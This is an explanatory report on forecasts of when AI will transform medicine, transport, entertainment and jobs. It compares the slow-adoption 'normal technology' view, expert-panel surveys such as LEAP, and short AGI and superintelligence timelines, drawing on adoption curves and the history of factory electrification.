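# When AI will change medicine, transport, entertainment and jobs: forecasts for the next two decades

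## What is being forecast, and what the terms mean

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) are attempts to predict when computer systems will do work that has so far needed a human mind, and how that will affect everyday life. AI researchers, economists, professional forecasters and AI companies all make them, and their dates for what sounds like the same event can be decades apart. Many of these forecasters expect AI to greatly change how people treat illness, travel, entertain themselves, earn a living and invest within about twenty years, even though they don't expect superintelligence soon. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best people at nearly all mental tasks.

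That claim predicts that ordinary fields will change greatly by roughly 2046 and that superintelligence will not arrive soon. "Soon" has no agreed length, but the first ten of the twenty years is a fair reading. The two predictions rest on different evidence, so either could be wrong while the other is right. Whether medicine looks different in 2046 depends on clinical trials, regulators and hospitals as much as on software, while whether superintelligence arrives by 2036 depends mostly on research inside a few laboratories.

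| | No superintelligence by about 2036 | Superintelligence by about 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Large change in everyday fields by about 2046 | Both halves true: the middle view | Only the half about large change is true: the short-timeline view |
| Modest change by about 2046 | Only the half about superintelligence is true: the slow-adoption view, if "decades" means more than two | Both halves false: none of the three main views |

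The slow-adoption view holds that AI will matter as much as electricity or the internet but will take decades to change society. Its best-known statement is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They don't say how many decades, so the view could fall on either side of a line in the table: twenty years into a change as large as electricity, a country might look transformed or might be halfway there. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace at which people and organizations change will limit how fast AI changes society. They also have their own two-by-two table, which sorts attitudes instead of outcomes, by how seriously someone takes AI's potential and how seriously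 they take the bottlenecks between that potential and daily life.

The middle view, typical of expert panels, is that AI will have very large effects by 2040 and reach human level around mid-century. The short-timeline view is that AI will match or surpass people at nearly all mental work within a few years. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

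In the remaining combination, superintelligence exists by 2036 but hospitals, roads and payrolls look much the same ten years later. Nobody prominent defends this view, though it is not absurd. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organization RAND, point out that legal, regulatory or strategic constraints could keep a very capable system inside the company that built it "for some time". A government would have to be unusually determined to keep it there for ten years.

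### Four dates for one technology

Two forecasters can name different years without disagreeing at all, because they are dating different events. Sarma and colleagues give the case of a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045. Both may be right. For everyday fields, four dates matter:

- the test date, when a system can do the task under test;
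- the sale date, when customers can buy the product;
- the majority-use date, when most of the people who could use it do;
- the statistics date, when figures on health, travel or pay show the effect.

For a driverless taxi, the test date is when a car completes a set of city routes with nobody at the wheel. The sale date is when a company opens a paid service, perhaps in only a few districts of one city. Several cities had passed that point by 2026. The majority-use date is the year when most taxi trips have no driver. The statistics date can be much later still, because taxis do only a small part of all driving. If taxis accounted for 2 percent of the miles driven in a country, and driverless ones crashed 80 percent less often, replacing every taxi would cut crashes by 1.6 percent. A drop that small could easily be hidden by normal variation from year to year. The effect on taxi drivers'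 pay would be visible much sooner.

Narayanan's slide talk *AI as Normal Technology*, which has the same title as the essay, similarly divides the path into methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. His example starts with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The product is an AI code editor, and the early adopters are individuals who use it to make simple apps.

On the length of the gaps, Sarma and colleagues cite research on the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. They contrast this with ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. These two figures, often quoted against each other, cover different periods. The factory figure runs to the statistics date, while the ChatGPT figure covers only the early uptake after the sale date. AI could easily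 repeat both patterns, with rapid early uptake and productivity gains that arrive decades later. Sarma and colleagues add that capable AI, unlike the dynamo, might shorten the gaps by helping with its own deployment.

The choice of date also shapes what people worry about. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so institutions have many chances to steer after the test date. Forecasters who fear a catastrophe focus on other dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several meanings of "timelines", including the time until AI has taken over AI research and the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome. A late statistics date will not reassure someone much if they think human decisions will soon stop mattering.

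### Why adoption tends to follow an S-shaped curve

The share of users usually follows a flattened S between the sale date and the majority-use date, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. Suppose 1 percent of a city's taxi trips are driverless this year and the share doubles every year. It would reach 64 percent after six years, but a seventh doubling would give an impossible 128 percent, so growth has to slow before then.

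The simplest model of the slowdown is the logistic curve. It assumes that new users mostly copy existing ones, so growth depends on both how many people already use a technology and how many don't yet. If *s* is the share of people who use it and *r* is the speed of spread, the share grows at a rate of *r* × *s* × (1 − *s*). While *s* is tiny, the share almost doubles at regular intervals. Growth slows near the top because few people are left to join. For example, the share of trips that are driverless would follow a logistic curve if the ratio of driverless trips to other trips started at 1 to 99 and doubled each year.

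| Years from the start | Share if it simply doubles | Share on the S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 4% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 16% | 13.9% |
| 6 | 64% | 39.3% |
| 7 | impossible | 56.4% |
| 10 | impossible | 91.2% |

A technology with 1 percent adoption will reach a majority in less than seven years if its adoption doubles every year, even though it looks insignificant now. If adoption doubles every three years instead, the majority is about twenty years away. Much of the disagreement between the slow-adoption view and its rivals is about how long each doubling takes.

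It is also hard to tell from early figures where the curve will flatten. If only 20 percent of trips had ever been open to driverless cars, the share after two years would be 3.5 percent instead of 3.9, a difference few surveys could detect. Some products never follow such a curve, because their makers give up or a regulator steps in.

### How to read a forecast

Five forecasters asked for the year by which there is a 50% chance that most taxi trips in a certain city will be driverless might answer 2031, 2034, 2038, 2047 and 2090. The median is the middle answer, 2038, with two earlier and two later. The average is 2048, because the 2090 answer alone raises it by about ten years. Most published forecasts use the median for that reason, though it hides how widely the forecasters disagree.

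A conditional forecast is a forecast of what follows if something else happens first. The forecaster who answered 2038 may, for example, see a 60 percent chance that parliament legalizes driverless taxis nationwide by 2030. She might then put the chance of a driverless majority by 2038 at 70 percent if parliament does so and 20 percent if it doesn't. Her overall chance would be 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 50 percent. A newspaper that reports "70 percent by 2038" has dropped the condition. The same thing happens to real forecasts, such as those of Lifland and colleagues, whose dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, even as they urge a pause.

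Resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding whether a forecast came true. Suppose the forecast is that driverless cars will carry more than half of a city's taxi trips, and in 2036 they carry 52 percent in December but 46 percent over the whole year. The event has happened if the criteria accept any single month, but not if they require a full calendar year. The criteria must also specify whether a car counts as driverless when a remote worker guides it past a road closure.

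### What counts as AGI, and what counts as superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means AI that can do the full range of what people can do, but that definition is too vague for forecasting a date. One of the more exact definitions comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a round of LEAP, the institute's repeated survey of experts. There, AGI is a system on the market that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. This report uses AGI in roughly this sense from here on.

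The institute's date for AGI is conditional. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and a median year of 2050 if that happens. This implies only about a 40 percent chance by 2050 (half of 80 percent), so the year when the overall chance reaches 50 percent is later. The calculation is rough because the two medians need not come from the same person. The question is settled by majority opinion among the panelists, who would have to judge for themselves whether a system meets the definition.

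*From AGI to ASI* (2026) sets a much lower bar for AGI, the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, compares AI with a well-educated adult across a set of mental abilities such as reasoning and memory. Sarma and colleagues report that the model GPT-4 scored 27 percent on this measure and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. The measure leaves out specialized job skills, so a system could score 100 percent and still be a poor tax accountant. Hendrycks and his co-authors state that it does not directly predict automation.

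These differences used to matter less. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, argued in 2026 that if AI had improved evenly, from the level of a preschooler to that of a PhD graduate, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Instead, AI turned out to be "jagged", very good at some things and weak at others, so it can meet the definitions years apart. She notes that serious people declared AGI achieved on three occasions between April 2025 and February 2026, while others put it a decade or more away. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* that crossing any such threshold would not in itself change anything for businesses or policymakers.

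*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest measurement of how far wording can move a date. The paper reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Some were asked when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others were asked the same about every *occupation*, and the date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues do not know why. The occupation question came after several about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and thinking through real jobs may have made people more cautious. Respondents may also have been thinking of the date of majority use, although both questions told them to consider feasibility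 and ignore adoption. This is an easy mistake to make, and Sarma and colleagues make it when they describe the 2116 figure as one that requires economic deployment.

An AGI date is worth very little without the exact question behind it, because even the form of the answer affects the forecast. For the question about tasks, researchers asked to name a year for a given probability put even odds 17 years away, while those asked to give a probability for a given year put them 34 years away.

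Definitions of superintelligence also vary. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines it as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to the definition given at the outset. *From AGI to ASI* sets a stricter standard, requiring a system to beat the best that large, well-coordinated groups of experts could achieve in virtually every field. Mowshowitz uses a looser definition that includes an AI that can fully automate AI research. A system built in 2030 could therefore disprove a forecast of "no superintelligence soon" under his definition but not under the stricter one. Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent, which would make any date for it meaningless.

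Forecasts that use different definitions of AI can be inconsistent with each other, as they are on Metaculus, a website where thousands of people post forecasts. In mid-2026, its median date was September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI and November 2030 for the first "general" AI. By late 2026, the median for its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* had moved up to April 2030. A separate question asked how long after the weakly general system the first superintelligence would come, and the median was 28 months. Adding that to September 2027 puts superintelligence in January 2030, before general AI.

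Different people answered the three questions, and adding medians is crude, but the criteria may also explain part of the discrepancy. According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the question from another forecasting site, the general system must pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human by exchanging text, images and audio. Sarma and colleagues note that some such criteria also include robotics. An AI that outperformed every living scientist could fail a test that includes robotics because it handled objects poorly.

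## The case that change will take decades

In an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor put AI's transformative effects decades away, even though they expect AI to become far more advanced than it was then. They offer this as the median outcome and give no probabilities. They care less than most forecasters about when AGI will arrive, because they think knowing when a laboratory will build a very capable system helps little in predicting when hospitals and offices will change. They also mean the essay as advice, and they recommend some of the slowness they predict.

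### Four stages, each with its own brakes

The essay's four stages are *invention*, *innovation*, *adoption* and *diffusion*, which appear in Narayanan's slide talk as methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. Diffusion here means the slower change in routines, organizations, laws and norms that lets people get the full value from a product. In the talk, each stage has its own measure and obstacles.

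| Stage | Usual measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Benchmarks (standard tests) | Herding, as researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Products | Uplift studies, which test whether people do better with the product | Unreliability, and the last details of making a product work |
| Early adoption | Surveys | Time to learn, and safety |
| Adaptation | Economic indicators | Changes to organizations, laws and norms |

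Benchmarks cover only the first row, so Narayanan and Kapoor distrust forecasts that start from test scores. They cite GPT-4, which reportedly scored in the top tenth on the American bar exam. The exam rewards recall of legal knowledge, which language models are best at, and barely tests the skills lawyers use every day. Reliability is a separate problem. A system that gets each step right 98 percent of the time, and never catches its own mistakes, will finish a 50-step job correctly only about 36 percent of the time.

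Safety concerns slow the next stage, especially where mistakes can kill. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, which Narayanan and Kapoor checked in draft, quotes their essay's example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool, made by the hospital software company Epic, looked accurate in internal tests, but in real hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that complex models will meet conditions their makers didn't foresee, so hospitals and regulators will insist on long trials, and use in such settings will lag invention by decades. The sepsis tool is good evidence that trials in real hospitals are necessary, but weaker evidence of how long they must take.

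The stages also feed back into each other. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, needed about three hours of training to surpass every human player. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of trial and error, but it took more than two decades because the failures had to happen on real roads. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with Narayanan, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra summarized the resulting speed limit by saying that developers have to wait for the data to come in, and that people may not want to be guinea pigs while developers fix the system's bugs.

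Much of what an AI would need to learn is also unavailable for training. Firms keep trade secrets, and a lot of know-how exists only in the heads of the people who do the work. New knowledge about medicines or economic policy requires experiments on people, which societies rightly limit. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about this loop, slow adoption delays the next generation of AI as well as the effects of the current one. According to Second Thoughts, their opponents reply that AI can learn some skills, such as programming, entirely in the laboratory, and that these might carry over to other skills.

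### What happened when factories went electric

The case for decades rests mostly on history, and mainly on the comparison with electric power in American factories. In the standard account, by the economic historian Paul David, the dynamo dates from the 1870s and factories took nearly half a century to reorganize around it, as DeLong summarizes in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, talking to Paul Krugman in *How Should We Think About the Economics of AI?*, says companies began to install electric motors in the 1880s but saw no big productivity gains for another 30 to 40 years. Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn't Technology Sped Up Productivity?* reports a similar pattern nationally. Productivity grew by less than 1.5 percent a year in the first 25 years after the electric motor and the internal combustion engine appeared, then grew twice as fast for a decade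 from 1915.

The delay came from the way factories used the motors. Buteau explains in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* that owners at first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the heavy overhead shafts that carried power to the machines. They gained almost nothing until each machine got its own small motor. Owners could then remove the shafts, put up lighter single-story buildings, and arrange the machines in the order of the work instead of clustering them around the power source.

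Steam power was also slow to produce gains. The IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that they came only after 1830, some sixty years after James Watt patented his engine. This was partly because workers had to move into factories, and partly because steam-powered industries were a small share of the economy. If such industries make up 5 percent of an economy and their productivity rises by 10 percent a year, they raise the whole economy's productivity by only half a percent a year.

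It is uncertain how much of this applies to AI. Some of the forty years went on building power stations and running wires, and most AI users need no equivalent because they already own a phone or a computer. But the work itself still has to be redesigned, and nobody has worked out how much of the forty years went on infrastructure and how much on redesign.

The starting date matters as much. If the gains from AI take 30 to 40 years, as Brynjolfsson says they did for electric motors, they will arrive between 2052 and 2062, counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022. Counting from 2012, when neural networks overtook older methods of labelling images, the range is 2042 to 2052. Only the earlier start allows for big gains by 2046, so the comparison with factories is some evidence against a transformed economy within twenty years, and much stronger evidence against one within five.

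### Research, hype, deployment and economic change

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) expects an even longer wait. He thinks people make wild forecasts because they confuse four processes that run at different speeds. He also grades his own dated predictions every year.

New research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes far longer. Brooks counts sixty years of research behind today's language models. After a breakthrough, people rush into the field, and major improvements come every six months or so. Hype spreads even faster. In mid-2025, no bus in San Francisco carried an advertisement for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. A year later, almost all the AI advertisements Brooks saw on buses were for agents.

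Deployment at scale is much slower, even for software, which costs nothing to copy. Brooks estimates that it takes twenty years or more. Every computer science graduate student had heard of Linux, the free operating system, within five years of its start in 1991, but Microsoft didn't adopt it until 2012. Machines take longer. Brooks first watched a talk about a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich in 1987. In 2026 he could ride home in a driverless taxi in San Francisco, but it dropped him at the wrong place, and the fleet was still tiny compared with the number of cars in the city. *Deployment at scale takes decades* also describes one of his own research ideas, which took thirty years to start becoming practical and now helps guide drones and mobile robots.

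Reshaping an economy is the slowest process. Brooks says it took more than fifty years of continuous deployment at scale in each of his examples, which include domesticated animals, household electricity, air travel and container shipping. A forecaster who sees improvements every six months during the gold rush and assumes the economy will change as quickly will predict that change too early.

The diagnosis is convincing, but the figure of fifty years is less well supported. Brooks dates the steps for Linux and self-driving cars but gives no start or end dates for the technologies that reshaped economies, and the figure depends heavily on when "at scale" begins. In factories, the gains came about forty years after the *first* motors, and so well under fifty years after their use became widespread, which suggests a shorter wait. Taken literally, his rule would mean that AI reshapes the economy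 in the 2070s.

A reader asked Brooks whether these cycles are getting shorter. Brooks answered that the reader was making the "this time is different" mistake, like everyone before him. That is a fair warning, but it doesn't answer the question. The history of computers doesn't settle it either, because the length of the wait depends on when you start counting. DeLong recalls that the economist Robert Solow could see computers everywhere in 1987 except in the productivity statistics, and that productivity surged in the late 1990s. That was over forty years after the first commercial machines of the early 1950s, about as long as the wait for electricity, but less than twenty years after the personal computers of around 1980.

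### Why they doubt superintelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect a superintelligent system, which might seem to make all this history irrelevant. In their September 2025 guide, they call the idea either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. The charge of incoherence starts from their view that people owe their abilities more to their tools than to their biology, and that AI is another tool. Each advance in AI therefore also raises what people can do, so a system meant to be far better than the best people has no fixed standard to meet.

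They also think most tasks have a ceiling on performance. Computers could far surpass people at chess because it depends on calculation. In his talk, Narayanan contrasts chess with writing, where the limit is intrinsic to the task, and with medical research, where the limit is current human knowledge. For example, even a brilliant system can't deduce the result of a drug trial that nobody has run.

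The essay draws two testable predictions from this: AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The essay attributes this to "irreducible error". Nobody, however intelligent, can expect to call a fair coin correctly more than half the time, and the essay argues that skilled human forecasters are already close to the equivalent limit for elections.

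Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, and argue that even a much smarter system would not automatically be powerful. People today control their surroundings far better than their distant ancestors did, with nearly the same genes. They expect firms to keep people in charge of AI because badly controlled systems make costly errors. They say recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI, would leave the main obstacles in place, because a system can't remove external limits by improving its own design.

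Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, objected that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think people are near the limit of forecasting accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that he was talking about biology, while they were talking about trained teams with good data and tools. Their answer clears up the misunderstanding, but forecasting tournaments are still needed to find out how close such teams are to the limit.

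The ceiling argument also leaves out speed and numbers. Second Thoughts points out that AI that thinks only as well as a human could still matter a great deal if a company ran a million copies of it at much higher speed. The argument about tools has a weakness too. If the people working with AI stop contributing anything, "people with AI" are no better than the AI alone, and most people would call that AI superintelligent. So the case against superintelligence is weaker than the case for slow adoption, and the two are largely independent. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

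### How the view had moved by late 2026

In 2025, Kapoor and colleagues thought the field was nowhere near recursive self-improvement, and their essay barely mentioned it. By November 2026 it was the first item on their research agenda. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they announced a non-profit, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, which will test how close AI is to doing open-ended research. They say they take the prospect of recursive self-improvement seriously, but they think most forecasts of it rely too heavily on tasks where success is easy to check.

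Their attitude to bottlenecks has also changed. The 2025 essay mostly explains why bottlenecks exist and why some should stay, while the 2026 article treats them as the starting point for reform. If AI speeds up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years, Kapoor and colleagues want to know whether the trials can be faster, for instance by testing some drugs in computer simulations. The 2025 essay used self-driving cars to illustrate why learning on real roads takes so long. The 2026 article cites resistance to those cars, "despite their being safer than humans", as an example of defending the status quo for its own sake.

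The original essay compared AI with electricity in its second sentence, so calling AI "transformative" is a smaller change than it looks. The central claim about what sets the pace of change also remains. But the four theses that now sum up the position give no number of years. If reform can shorten a clinical trial, the length of the delay depends partly on politics and can't be determined in advance from history.

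### Does a billion users count as adoption?

By late 2026, about four years after ChatGPT appeared, more than a billion people were using generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reconcile such rapid uptake with a theory of slow adoption by arguing that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can put a new capability in front of hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what.

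Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study which found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. Averaged over all workers, that is 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week. The estimated gain in labor productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, as if AI made each hour of use 25 percent more productive. The same study found that generative AI had spread faster than the personal computer, which reached 20 percent of adults in three years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were expensive and their owners may have used them for many more hours, so adoption of generative AI could well be slower when measured by hours of use.

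The guide reports that almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. It also says that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began to choose the right model automatically. Much of the obstacle seems to have been that users had to pick the model from a menu. Changing how a hospital works is harder, but the episode shows that some barriers to deeper use are in the product and can be removed quickly.

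The best-known evidence for rapid adoption is how quickly ChatGPT reached 100 million users, usually shown in a chart. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the chart compares ChatGPT with social networks, which are of little use until one's friends join, and with Netflix, which required a subscription. Threads, a social app, grew at least as fast at first and then disappointed. ChatGPT's growth soon slowed, and it took another year to go from 100 million users to 200 million. Doubling every year is still extremely fast, however, and would take a product from 100 million users to a billion in less than three and a half years.

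The billion users count as adoption in the ordinary sense, and they show that AI can reach people much faster than electricity did, but they don't show that it has changed how people work. Narayanan and Kapoor concede only that instant access has probably made diffusion "slightly faster". Their view still has support among historians. Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, told a conference in November that people are taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". But the work-hours figures are more than two years old and reflect the use of much weaker systems. A new survey of work hours with the same questions would help settle the dispute more than another count of users.

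### Whether "normal" is the right word, and whether AI could do the adapting

People have argued about the label "normal technology" nearly as much as about the forecast. A review in the online law journal Jotwell predicts that the label will become a catchphrase and that people will misread it, though to good effect. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a more substantial objection. It reads Narayanan as expecting a gradual path, over a few decades, to AGI or something very like it, and argues that even the Industrial Revolution is too small a comparison for that. When machines replaced muscle, people moved to work that used their brains, but it isn't clear where they would go if machines took over that work too. Another critic, oliviahelens, grants in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies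 that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never meant to sort technologies into normal and abnormal ones. They say "AI as Technology" would have been a better title, but it would not have conveyed their opposition to treating AI as an exception. Their core claim is that a long chain of causes runs from a more capable system to an effect on society, and they describe this claim as very weak. They also decline to predict what lies beyond the world they describe, which they consider as impossible to foresee as computers were at the start of the Industrial Revolution.

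This answers the complaint about the word, but someone who expects AGI in 2030 could also accept that the chain is long in the sense of having many links. The claim that going through them takes decades is much stronger and needs the historical evidence to support it.

A more direct challenge to that evidence is that AI might do the adapting itself. Factory owners had to rebuild around the electric motor because it couldn't adapt to existing factories. Second Thoughts suggests that, unlike earlier technologies, a flexible enough AI could fit into a job without people having to restructure it. Start-ups or lightly regulated countries could also move first and force cautious competitors to follow, much as Uber did when it disregarded taxi laws.

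Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the hardest barriers are coordination problems, which no single user can solve, however good the software. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the harm the delay does. They add that AI often speeds up a part of the job that wasn't the bottleneck. If both sides in a lawsuit can draft documents ten times faster, they may file more of them.

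Each side is right about different kinds of work. AI could have designed the single-story factory in an afternoon, but the owner would still have had to pay for it and build it. Similarly, a new medicine still has to go through trials in patients, and a driverless truck needs permission to use the road. In bookkeeping or customer support, however, most of what a firm would have to rebuild is software and written procedures, which AI can increasingly produce itself. The delay could therefore shrink to a few years in office work but remain decades long in hospitals.

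## What panels of experts expect by 2030, 2040 and 2050

The middle view is the median of the dates and percentages that many people gave when researchers surveyed them. Its fullest source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed roughly every month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel and its first three surveys, or waves. Narayanan, a leading advocate of the slow-adoption view, is one of the paper's co-authors.

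### Who is on the panel

The institute sought experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult about AI. In the first three waves, 339 experts completed at least one survey: 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. More than half of the computer scientists are professors, and 20 of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The surveys also include about 1,400 members of the American public and 60 superforecasters, who forecast accurately in earlier tournaments. Most of them earned the title by finishing in the top 2 percent of a tournament on world politics, so their record is mostly in a subject other than AI.

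Only 280 of the roughly 4,000 experts on the institute's list completed a survey, though it also admitted some people whom invitees had recommended. Such a low response rate matters if the people who answer hold unusual views. About 28 percent of respondents, compared with 14 percent of invitees, had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and effort to wherever they do the most good. The institute counted anyone working on AI safety as affiliated with the movement. Employees of leading AI laboratories made up 18 percent of invitees but only 8 percent of respondents.

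Murphy and colleagues correct for this by weighting, giving more weight to answers from underrepresented groups and less to those from overrepresented groups. This barely changed the main results, but weighting can't correct for differences within a group. Experts took a median of 44 minutes to complete the survey. If laboratory employees who find that much time think differently from their busier colleagues, giving their answers more weight won't correct for the difference.

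### How the institute asks and scores its questions

Each wave has five or six questions, with background information and resolution criteria. In one question, panelists forecast what percentage of American electricity will go to training and running AI in 2027, 2030 and 2040. The institute told them that it would count the electricity used by servers specialized for AI, and that it estimated the 2024 figure at 1.0 percent. It will take the answer from credible published statistics or, if there are none, from at least three outside experts. The median expert forecast was 7 percent for 2030 and 12 percent for 2040.

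For many quantities, panelists give a low, a middle and a high figure. They see a 25 percent chance that the actual value will be below the low figure and a 25 percent chance that it will be above the high one. Private investment in AI worldwide was $130 billion in 2024, by the institute's measure, and the median low, middle and high figures for 2030 were $175 billion, $260 billion and $400 billion.

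Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and the most accurate can win prizes. The scoring rule is designed so that forecasters do best by giving their honest estimates. On the low figure, a forecaster loses three points for each dollar she guesses too high and one point for each dollar she guesses too low. If she raised her honest low figure by a dollar, she would expect to lose three points in one case out of four and gain one point in each of the other three, so she has nothing to gain by raising it.

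However, nobody will be able to check the forecasts for 2040 or 2050 for a long time. The institute has committed to at least three years of surveys, which will end before those dates. Murphy and colleagues hope to identify panelists who do well on short-term questions and then give more attention to their long-term forecasts. That is sensible, but someone who predicts next year's test scores well may have no special insight into 2050.

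### How superforecasters and the public compare

In the first three waves, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71 percent of Murphy and colleagues' comparisons, and more in 21 percent. Superforecasters were much closer to the experts. Their answers were statistically indistinguishable from the experts' in 69 percent of comparisons, and they expected less progress in most of the rest. Their forecast for driverless ride-hailing in 2030 was less than half the experts', but they were more optimistic than the experts about drugs discovered with AI.

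By spring 2026, superforecasters, who had earlier seemed the more cautious group, expected AGI sooner than experts did, with a median year of 2047 compared with 2050. They also expected that by 2028 AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, with 80 percent success. The experts expected this by 2030 and the public by 2037.

Neither superforecasters nor subject experts have a clearly better record of accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions from a 2022 tournament. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared forecasts with the following 18 months of AI progress and found that the experts did better, though both groups expected too little progress.

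### How much AI will matter by 2040

In the survey wave of April 20 to May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists how AI's effect on society by the end of 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. Panelists divided 100 percent among the levels of a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. He modelled it on the Richter scale for earthquakes, so each level stands for a much larger effect than the one below. The table shows the average for each group.

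| Level | Examples | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10: changes the fate of the planet | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |
| 9: technology of the millennium | Agriculture, the Industrial Revolution | 24% | 23% |
| 8: technology of the century | Electricity, automobiles | 35% | 34% |
| 7 or lower | Credit cards, social media, the VCR | 30% | 34.5% |

Experts gave a 70 percent chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity by 2040, up from 63 percent when the institute first asked in summer 2025. Their probability for level 9 or higher rose less, from 32 to 35 percent.

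The two surveys did not have exactly the same respondents, but forecasts also rose among people who answered both. The experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely changed. In the first survey, the largest group of superforecasters thought "technology of the decade" was the most likely outcome. Nine months later, the largest group chose "technology of the century". But among the experts and superforecasters who answered twice, 15 percent raised their forecast by more than one level and 11 percent lowered it by more than one.

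People who expect slow adoption also compare AI with electricity, so the two views differ mainly on timing. Factories took about forty years to get the main gains from electric motors. If AI had as large an effect as electricity by 2040, that would be only 18 years after ChatGPT's release.

The panel's answer is good evidence that experts expect AI to be important, but weaker evidence of when they expect that to happen. A panelist who chose "technology of the century" may have meant that AI will have changed daily life that much by 2040, or only that people will recognize its importance by then. The institute considers the question inherently subjective and will never resolve it, and in the first wave it offered prizes for thoughtful explanations instead of accuracy.

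### The chance of AGI by 2046

The panel's median year for AGI, 2050, assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80 percent chance. On the same assumption, the median expert saw a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 to remove the assumption lowers those chances to 20 percent and 60 percent.

| By the end of | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
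|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2046 (interpolated) | 41% | 33% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2057 (interpolated) | about 62% | about 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The panel's answers imply roughly a one-in-three chance of AGI within the next twenty years, and even odds only in the late 2050s. These estimates, like the interpolated rows, assume that the chance rises steadily between the panel's dates. The conditional chance rises from 25 percent in 2039 to 50 percent in 2050, so it reaches about 41 percent by 2046. Multiplying by 0.8 gives an overall chance of 33 percent. An overall chance of 50 percent requires a conditional chance of 62.5 percent (50 divided by 0.8), which is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065.

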